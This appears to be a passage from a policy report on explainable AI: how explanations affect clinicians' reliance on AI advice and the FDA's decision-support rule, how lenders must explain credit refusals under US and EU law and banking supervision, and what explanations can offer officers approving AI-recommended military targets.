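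Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, two participants each reduced their error by 7.1 days, while two others increased theirs by 4.4 and 4.6 days. In all, six improved and four got worse. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including participants' age and experience, predicted who would benefit, but those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve.

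The comments show why participants differed. One said the explanation improved their trust by showing which part of the image the model was using. Another found that the matching images were often unrelated to the one on the screen. A third lost interest in the algorithm and stopped looking at its predictions. A fourth felt that no explanation was needed beyond proof of the model's accuracy.

The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model:

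weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220 and she then changes her estimate to 213, she has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model's estimate, a weight of 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, which was not a significant change.

This study did include bad advice, because the model made natural mistakes. The researchers defined overreliance as moving towards an estimate worse than one's own first estimate, and underreliance as failing to move towards a better one. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was again not a significant change. Confidence rose slightly, but trust in the model did not.

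With ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the changes. The study still gives hospitals a reason to look at individual results before they adopt a tool, because explanations can make some doctors perform worse even when the average improves slightly.

### Most studies don't test wrong advice

The review by Ud Din and colleagues looks much more favourable at first. They grouped the results by what each study had explicitly measured:

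| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The safety row covers the only six of the 51 studies that explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. In one, clinicians followed 86% of recommendations on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. The two positive results came from designs meant to slow people down or show them opposing arguments, not from ordinary explanations.

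The 24 positive results on trust are therefore weak evidence about safety. Some of the 23 positive results on decisions don't isolate the effect of explanations, because they compare doctors who had AI and explanations with doctors who had neither. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The review counts this as a positive result, although adding heat maps did not significantly improve accuracy over predictions alone.

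Studies that use only correct advice can't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but every recommendation in it was right, so an explanation that made people follow any advice would also have improved accuracy. Several studies in the review found that explanations improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong.

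The studies were also small, and about two-thirds had ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because of their size. The eight with a low risk had less encouraging results for heat maps. When 45 emergency doctors used a program with Grad-CAM heat maps during real shifts, they did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was very accurate. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, and more detail did not always improve their trust or accuracy.

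A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), found the same division. It covered 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways to show uncertainty. Thirty-eight of these reported benefits and 22 reported problems such as extra mental effort or overreliance, so at least seven must have reported both.

Ud Din and colleagues suggest that explanations based on examples or named medical concepts may help doctors more than heat maps do, but the evidence is thin. In one study, example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

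### The US rule on checking a recommendation

US law assumes that doctors can sometimes check software for themselves, and it regulates such software less. Under a law passed in 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised in January 2026, sets out its non-binding interpretation of them. The software must:

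- not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace
- display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's record or treatment guidelines
- support or give recommendations to a health professional
- be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any condition can still be sold, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. The program that scores chest X-rays fails the first condition with or without a heat map. A program that uses only the radiologist's written report might qualify, so the fourth condition matters most for software that works from records.

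The FDA doesn't rule out software just for being a black box. Even when software is complex or secret, the agency recommends that developers explain in plain language what information it uses, how they built and validated it, which patients the data came from and how well it performed. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unusual data in a patient's record. Most of this information describes the model in general, but the FDA also wants doctors to understand how the logic applied to the individual patient.

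In one of its examples, a program reads a woman's medical record and latest mammogram report and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the doctor has time to consider the advice. The program still fails the fourth condition because the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the program considers, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

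Urgent decisions fail the condition too, since the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review. A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from ordinary records may escape regulation, but one that predicts it for the next 24 hours may not. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or miss something because no alert appeared. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as urgent, or directly addressed how AI products could meet the conditions.

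Time alone doesn't guarantee a useful review. Jabbour's participants were answering a survey, not treating an emergency, and the biased models still misled them.

### Could a plausible explanation satisfy the rule?

Suppose the developer of the mammogram program supplies all the missing information, including a SHAP list of the variables that mattered most. The doctor reads "family history, dense tissue, age" and agrees. If the model actually relied on which clinic the woman attended, and the list attributed the clinic's influence to variables that differ between clinics, the doctor would have agreed with a false explanation.

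Such a program could plausibly meet the wording of the fourth condition, which concerns what the software is intended to enable. The FDA suggests that some developers test whether their presentation is usable. A usability test can show that doctors understand the list, but not that the list is faithful. The program would therefore not serve the condition's purpose, which is to have doctors rely on their own judgement. The developer would also have avoided device regulation, under which the FDA could have demanded evidence that might expose the fault.

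The rule works better when the doctor can check the advice without having to trust an explanation of the model. In another FDA example, software lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guideline it follows and shows how the patient fits the criteria. The doctor can then compare the advice with the guideline. This is harder when a model has learned patterns that no guideline contains.

For those, regulators could ask whether doctors who see the explanation reject wrong advice. Nicolson and colleagues similarly propose that regulators assess how well explanations support different users. They criticise the EU's AI Act for assuming that tools for interpreting an AI's output will improve human oversight.

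Device regulation doesn't guarantee such evidence either. Lunde (2026) reports in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that only 0.2% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared or approved had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

The FDA is considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as language models. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes a proposal to rate these devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The agency received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing hospitals and doctors argue that developers should be responsible for the devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be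 held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a rule that relies on doctors to check them.

### What a doctor can tell the patient

Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption. The rule is written for software that advises a professional, who can tell patients only what she knows.

Suppose the woman with the cough must decide whether to have a biopsy. She needs to know how likely cancer is, what the biopsy could do to her and what might happen if she waits. The program can help estimate the likelihood of cancer if the hospital knows how often patients like her, with similar scores, turned out to have it. Her doctor can explain that figure without understanding the network.

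A heat map is riskier to pass on to a patient. If the doctor says, "The program flagged you because of this spot", she is presenting a location as a reason, and the patient may consent based on a reason that nobody has checked. She could instead say that the program gave the film a high score, and that she looked at the area it highlighted and sees a spot there that she would want to test anyway.

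## Can banks explain credit decisions to applicants and supervisors?

A US lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant the real reasons. Congress created this duty in the 1970s, so lending is one of the few fields where the law has long required something close to a faithful explanation. European courts and lawmakers have added similar rights since 2023. Banks must also satisfy their supervisors, the public agencies that check whether banks are sound and obey the law. Lenders can usually list reasons even for a black box's decisions, but showing that those reasons are correct is much harder.

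### The US duty to give specific reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B, which implements the act, sets out what a lender must tell people when it refuses them credit, closes their account or worsens its terms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the regulation and summarises its requirements in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). The lender must provide a statement of its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get one. The reasons must be specific and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a reason that merely sounds sensible doesn't meet the standard.

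According to the CFPB, these notices have two purposes. They help prevent and expose discrimination, because the lender has to commit to a reason. They also show applicants what to improve, or which mistake in their records to correct. One notice may not serve both purposes equally well. If the main reason was a short credit history, saying so is accurate, but the applicant can only wait.

A lender must name the real factor behind a denial even if its connection with repayment is unclear, but it doesn't have to explain the connection. Under Regulation B's official commentary, the lender can list "length of residence" in the notice without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. It also doesn't have to say how much longer would have been enough.

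A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies to anyone who uses a credit report against a person, including landlords, employers and insurers. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it along with the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. A lender can't simply copy those factors into its ECOA notice, because they explain the score and not necessarily the decision. If the lender's own model combines a score bought from a credit agency with six other facts about the applicant, the decision may have depended on one of those facts.

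### From attributions to a short list of reasons

With a scorecard, the lender can see how many points an applicant lost on each factor. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so an attribution method has to supply them. The lender might then draw up the notice as follows:

1. Choose a group of applicants for comparison.
2. Calculate how much each input lowered this applicant's score relative to that group.
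3. Combine inputs that measure nearly the same thing.
4. Rank the results and keep the largest few.
5. Turn each one into a phrase from a prepared list.

Even if the attributions are faithful, choices made in the other steps can make the notice misleading. The first is the choice of comparison group, which can change the main reason for a refusal, as it did in the earlier loan example. Regulation B doesn't settle which group to use. Its official commentary, written with scorecards in mind, allows the lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

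Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 200 points, and an applicant scores 170:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 30 | 45 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 36 |
| Recent missed payments | 50 | 54 | 60 |
| Income | 40 | 46 | 42 |
| Time at current address | 30 | 30 | 26 |
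| Total | 170 | 205 | 202 |

Compared with all applicants, she lost the most points on card balances (15) and length of credit history (10). Compared with applicants who barely passed, she lost the most on length of credit history (16) and missed payments (10). A lender that lists two reasons could truthfully send her either pair, but the first wouldn't tell her that her missed payments had counted against her. If the lender listed four reasons, she would get the same four either way, in a different order. This example has only five factors, though, and in a model with hundreds of inputs, the two lists could have little in common.

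Grouping also affects what appears on the list. Suppose the 15 points she lost on card balances came from three inputs: the balance on her fullest card, the total across all her cards and the number of cards near their limit. She lost 5 points on each. If the lender ranks every input separately, length of credit history (10 points) and income (6) rank first and second, and a two-item list leaves out card balances altogether. If the lender combines the three inputs, card balances rank first.

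But combining factors can also hide a reason. If a missed payment lowered another applicant's score by 10 points and years of earlier on-time payments raised it by 8, a single factor called "payment history" would show a loss of only 2. That factor might not make the list, although his score would have been 10 points higher without the missed payment.

The last step is choosing the words. The CFPB publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, but it says that ticking the closest one doesn't satisfy the law if it isn't the real reason. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, a notice citing "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes that people in that profession earn less. She might then send more payslips, which would make no difference.

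A label can also be true but too broad. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably not specific enough. The lender would likely have to name the type of shop or the goods. The Federal Trade Commission, another consumer protection agency, alleged in a 2008 complaint that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs, a reason few customers would guess from "purchasing history".

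### Do commercial tools find the right reasons?

Many lenders buy software to explain their models. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test tools from seven companies in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They tested the tools on models of credit-card default that ranged from simple to complex. To check whether a tool had identified inputs that mattered, the researchers compared how much the model's prediction changed when they altered those inputs and when they altered inputs picked at random.

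Some tools reliably identified important inputs, even in the complex models. But no tool was best on every test, and the results depended on how people set up and used the tools. The study is good evidence that a lender can do much better than guessing when it gives reasons for a black-box model's decisions. It is weaker evidence that the lender can meet the legal standard, because a tool that beats random choice can still miss the principal reason for a particular refusal.

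Lenders also have no universally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors around the world. The paper cites a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods. Half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

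Even explanations that experts recommend can fail to show whether a factor counted for or against the customer. In an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take from an international body of insurance supervisors, an insurer tells a customer that her premium depended on driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). The percentages don't show whether her driving history raised or lowered the premium, so a customer with an excellent record could conclude that the insurer thought she was a bad driver.

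### What happened to the US guidance on black boxes?

The CFPB addressed black-box models in Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022. The agency said that a lender can't excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In announcing the circular, it added that lenders may not use technology that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote in the circular notes that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these methods, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A strict reading would rule out any credit model whose explanations can't be checked.

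Neither circular is in effect any more. In a notice of 12 May 2025 in the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB withdrew both of them along with dozens of other guidance documents. The agency gave three general reasons:

- It now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies.
- It is cutting back its own enforcement and leaving more of it to other agencies.
- Companies had no strong claim to rely on guidance that was not binding in the first place.

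The notice says that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final and that the agency may reissue some of the documents. The CFPB's web page for the 2023 circular now says only that the content has been archived.

The duty still applies. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal didn't change the statute, Regulation B or the official commentary, and that the notice didn't criticise the content of any particular circular. Courts can still adopt the circulars' reasoning if they find it persuasive. NCLC supports consumers in such cases, so it has an interest in this reading, but the 2023 circular itself stated that it imposed no legal requirements on lenders, and its main points about accuracy and specificity came from the regulation and the commentary. In August 2026, NCLC (2026) urged the House Financial Services Committee to preserve consumer protections as lenders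 adopt AI.

The practical change is in enforcement, because the CFPB said it would not prioritise action against companies that ignore the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general, other federal agencies and applicants can still act. But applicants can't see the model, so they have little reason to sue over a false explanation if the notice looks plausible.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule made three core changes. It removed liability for disparate impact (harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral), narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons.

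The rule affects what an applicant can do with the reason she is given. Suppose a notice gives her postcode as a reason, and using postcodes leads the lender to refuse far more black applicants than white ones. Under the amended regulation, this is unlawful only if someone designed or applied the postcode factor intending to favour or harm people because of a protected characteristic. Greenberg Traurig note that state laws in New York and Illinois may still allow a claim based on the effect alone, and that courts may reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. An accurate notice could still give her the first evidence for a case.

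### A refused phone contract worth €10 a month

Europe's leading case on explaining automated decisions began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator refused because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The score that Dun & Bradstreet later disclosed looked excellent, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

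The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that an Austrian court then found Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company had not given CK "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, or at least had not properly explained why it couldn't. When CK tried to enforce that judgment, a second Austrian court had to decide what the company must hand over, and it asked the EU court for guidance.

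On 27 February 2025, the EU court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, and can challenge the decision. The court added that it could be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Merely handing over an algorithm would not be concise and intelligible enough.

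These requirements mean that an explanation must describe the procedure the company actually used, in terms the customer can understand. A complete formula that the customer can't read would fail, so using an interpretable model isn't enough by itself. Somebody still has to explain the model in plain language. The court did not decide whether a list of SHAP values would be enough. A company could argue that the list shows how it used the data, and a customer could reply that an average over imaginary applicants is not the procedure the company applied. A counterfactual is easier to defend because the company can run the altered data through the real model.

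The court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain a decision just because it believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National laws may not contain a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

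The phone company had made the final decision, but Dun & Bradstreet had to provide the explanation. An earlier case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, shows why an agency can owe an explanation for someone else's refusal. A woman who couldn't get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

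In December 2023 the EU court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would be left without an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the credit agency had calculated the score, and the agency wouldn't have to explain it because it hadn't refused anybody. The ruling leaves open how strong the reliance must be. If a bank officer reads the score along with a full application and often departs from it, the agency can argue that a person made the decision.

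### Newer European rights

Since 20 November 2026, a new Consumer Credit Directive has given borrowers more specific rights. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether an applicant can repay, she can ask for a person to get involved. She can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give her own view, and ask the lender to review the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

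These rights apply whether or not the machine in effect made the decision, so the lender can't avoid them by having an employee approve every refusal. But they wouldn't have helped CK, because an ordinary service contract with monthly payments doesn't count as consumer credit.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

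Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but relies on the same high-risk category, so applicants may find it hard to use before then.

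| Law | Who must explain | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | The lender | The specific, principal reasons for the decision |
| GDPR (EU) | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The procedure and principles applied to their data |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | The lender | An explanation of the assessment, with human involvement and a review |
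| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The organisation that uses the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

US law requires lenders to give applicants a short list of reasons. The European rights are broader and vaguer, and they put more emphasis on letting the applicant contest the decision. A lender operating in both places could satisfy the US rule by citing "length of credit history" and still have to explain to a European applicant how it used that history.

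### How supervisors' rules can exclude complex models

Supervisors worry instead that a bank's model will underestimate how many borrowers will default, leading the bank to lend too much and keep too little capital, its cushion against losses. They therefore want to know whether the model works across the whole loan book, and whether anyone at the bank would notice if it stopped working. The Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, wrote in 2001 that a "black box" that bank staff don't understand well gives no confidence in the bank's ratings, as quoted by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

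They reviewed guidelines on managing the risks of models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Most don't mention explainability. But several ordinary requirements assume it, and a large neural network can fail them:

- Many guidelines expect directors and senior managers to understand a model well enough to challenge it.
- The bank must document the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations.
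- Independent reviewers must judge whether its design is sound, as well as whether its predictions come true.
- Under the US guidance of 2011, staff should be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs don't make sense.

Models that a bank has bought are harder to explain, because the seller may refuse to reveal how they work. US and Japanese supervisors allowed banks to adjust their checks in that case. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that doesn't fully understand a bought model must treat it as unfit for use. Banks must also follow set procedures whenever they change a model, and it is unclear what counts as a change when a model updates itself with new data.

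Supervisors also expect more frequent and more intensive checks on riskier models, and complexity is one of the things that makes a model risky. Explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic. The policy is still reasonable if opacity hides mistakes, as it did in the pneumonia neural networks that might have led hospitals to send asthmatic patients home.

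Banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must show that the results are "plausible and intuitive". Dutch supervisors, whom the paper cites, observed that AI can produce estimates that are unintuitive but better than those of traditional models. A strict reading of the rule would exclude such a model and might allow one that is plausible but wrong. The rule makes more sense as a reason to investigate surprising results, because supervisors need further evidence to tell whether a result is a discovery or an error in the data.

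### Accepting less explainability in return for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors openly recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. As a first step, banks would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing the two in varied scenarios, including some with very different inputs. Supervisors would ask for more explainability where mistakes have serious consequences or where customers are owed reasons.

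The more radical step is a waiver. A bank could use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and falls short only by a limited amount. In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards such as:

- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable results
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
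- stricter control of data and more human oversight
- circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions.

Where the model could do serious damage to the bank or its customers, the bank should also be ready to stop using it quickly.

The proposal is more cautious about calculating capital. Supervisors could allow complex models only for some kinds of loans, or set a higher output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its required capital. Suppose the standard method requires €100 million and the bank's models produce a figure of €60 million. The current global floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank needs €72.5 million. With an 85% floor for opaque models, it would need €85 million. The bank would still benefit from a better model, but a badly mistaken one could do less harm.

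A complex model's apparent advantage depends heavily on which simpler model the bank compares it with. The advantage can look several times larger against logistic regression than against a good generalized additive model, as the comparisons of tabular models showed. A bank that wanted a waiver would therefore have a strong incentive to choose the weaker model for comparison. Supervisors could prevent this by requiring a serious attempt at an interpretable model, much as Rudin proposes. The paper mentions in a footnote that Canadian experts doubt whether complex models always predict better, but its main argument rests on the assumption that some clearly do.

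Performance is also hard to measure in lending. A bank learns whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. A model that wrongly refuses a whole group of good borrowers could therefore look excellent in the bank's records.

A waiver from a supervisor's guidelines wouldn't release a bank from its duty to applicants. ECOA has no exception for models that perform well. Stability tests and circuit breakers may protect the bank, but they don't give a rejected applicant her reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that existing guidelines on model risk don't explicitly cover banks' responsibility to affected customers, and say the guidelines should. Until they do, a supervisor could be satisfied with a model that leaves the bank unable to meet its duty to rejected applicants.

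### US supervisors in 2026

US agencies have since loosened their rules on models without adopting this bargain. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk (the Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance will be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance still covers checking whether a model's design is sound and comparing its predictions with outcomes, but it sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticise a bank for not following it.

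The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. The agencies call both novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance therefore covers a bank's use of boosted trees to score applicants, but not its use of a language model to read their applications. The agencies said they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI.

The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and its 2021 handbook on model risk. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook called for a decision on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. Their account of the US rules therefore describes documents that no longer apply.

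On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a separate framework that covers much of what the April guidance left out. Following an executive order from September, it uses the term "super intelligence" for the technologies that earlier documents called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and advises bank examiners on many uses, including credit decisions. It tells examiners they may judge risk by the consequences of failure and by how much authority a system has, rather than by how sophisticated it is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

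The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of about ten factors that a bank could consider when it rates a system's risk, along with others such as reversibility and data sensitivity. The framework also states that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, and that opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. Like the April guidance, it sets no enforceable requirements.

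Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the OCC's framework leaves borrowers unprotected, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group says the framework doesn't address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and lets banks decide how AI affects fair lending. It also objects that the framework omits the principle that directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. In a report published the week before, the group called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

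The criticism about responsibility is partly about wording. Morrison Foerster's summary says that directors and senior managers "may" set limits on AI risk and name the executives accountable for it, which is much weaker than saying that the directors and managers are responsible. The summary also supports the complaint about inconsistency. It says that the board may set a separate appetite for AI risk (how much of that risk the bank will accept), while the OCC's text says that banks don't have to define one and that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category.

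ECOA already largely guarantees the explanations Better Markets is asking for, and the OCC can't take that guarantee away. But the guarantee depends on somebody checking whether the stated reasons are true. Because the CFPB is enforcing less and the OCC's framework is optional, the group's other proposal, an independent audit of lending models, would add more than a second guarantee of an explanation. An auditor with access to the model could take a sample of refusals, change the factor named in each notice to an acceptable value and see how often the decision changes. When it didn't change, the auditor would have to find out whether the notice was false or the applicant had several problems at once.

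## What can explanations offer soldiers using AI to choose targets?

Unlike a rejected borrower, someone whom a military system wrongly selects as a target cannot ask for the reasons or contest them. An explanation can help that person only before the strike, by showing the approving officer that the recommendation is wrong.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

Armed forces keep most details of their targeting systems secret, but decision-support systems for targeting broadly work like this:

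1. Drones, satellites, intercepted messages and phone records supply the data.
2. Software detects objects such as vehicles in the images and links people, phones and places across databases.
3. The system combines these records into possible targets, which it may score or rank.
4. The same system or another program estimates how many civilians are nearby.
5. Analysts check the target, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.

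The main US system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite research in which an Army unit of 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Maven's use against Iran in 2026 is known mainly from press reports, which describe information reaching commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

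Israel has confirmed part of its system. In 2019 it announced a directorate to build a bank of targets before a war, because the air force used to run out of them within weeks (RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*). Israeli officials have credited a system called the Gospel with raising the number of targetable sites in Gaza from 50 a year to over 100 a day.

Claims about a second system, Lavender, are disputed. Anonymous sources told journalists that it picked out suspected militants and that operators approved its choices quickly, mostly by confirming that the target was a man. Fortune (2024) could not verify these accounts. The Israeli army denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and called Lavender a "database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In September 2026, the army rejected the testimony of 24 anonymous insiders in the documentary *NAZA*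 (CNA, *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, 2026).

### Why a target is harder to explain than a loan

Officers may have very little time. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, though each decision may have taken longer, since several teams can work at once and planners can prepare targets months ahead. Still, an explanation that takes five minutes to check would be hard to use at that pace. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

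Secrecy can also limit what an explanation reveals. If a recommendation depends on an informant, the system may have to hide who he is even from the officer who approves the strike. She might read "human source, reliable" and be unable to ask how he knows.

The enemy also adapts. A militant who learns that his phone is being used to find him can hand it to a cousin. The system could then accurately report that it chose a house because the phone was there, and the officer would still bomb the wrong family. Similarly, according to a commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, opacity becomes especially dangerous when an adversary interferes, as Russia does in Ukraine by using electronic warfare against command systems.

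Armies often don't find out whom they hit, whereas a bank learns within a year or two whether a borrower repaid. The dead may be under rubble in territory the attacker doesn't control, and the two sides may disagree about who they were. Outside researchers have tried to find out for themselves. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early US use of Maven in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The timing alone can't show that Maven caused the increase.

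### What the law requires a commander to judge

The law of armed conflict doesn't require anyone to explain an algorithm. It requires commanders to make judgements, for which they need information:

| Rule | What the commander must judge | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether the target is military | What links this house to a fighter, and how recent the link is |
| Proportionality | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | How the software counted civilians, and whom it could have missed |
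| Precautions | What she can feasibly do to verify the target and reduce the harm | Which sources agree, and how long another check would take |

A score of 0.87 or a bare estimate of four civilians provides none of this. People familiar with Israel's methods told reporters that its software counted civilians from drone footage and phones connecting to cell towers (NZ Herald). A commander who knew this could ask whether the count missed small children, who don't carry phones.

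*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that the duty to verify a target appears most prominently in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the US nor Israel has joined the protocol, but both accept that attackers must take feasible precautions.

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, makes the legal case for explainability in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He argues that a commander can't make a reasonable judgement about facts she doesn't know, and can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led to its selection. Proportionality is even harder to judge because, although a program may estimate civilian deaths well, the military value of destroying a bridge depends on the wider battle and can change overnight. If software weighs the deaths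 against the military value in a way nobody can follow, the commander loses control of the judgement, and investigators will struggle to review it.

Sullivan wants commanders to know both what information led to a recommendation and how the model weighed it. It is easier to defend requiring the information. A clear, recent photograph of a missile launcher in a courtyard gives a commander grounds to attack, even if nobody can explain how a neural network found it among a million images. If the photograph is years old, even a perfect account of the network's calculations doesn't give her those grounds. How the model weighed the information matters more when the evidence is a pattern, such as a man's calls, movements and contacts, because no single item would justify the attack.

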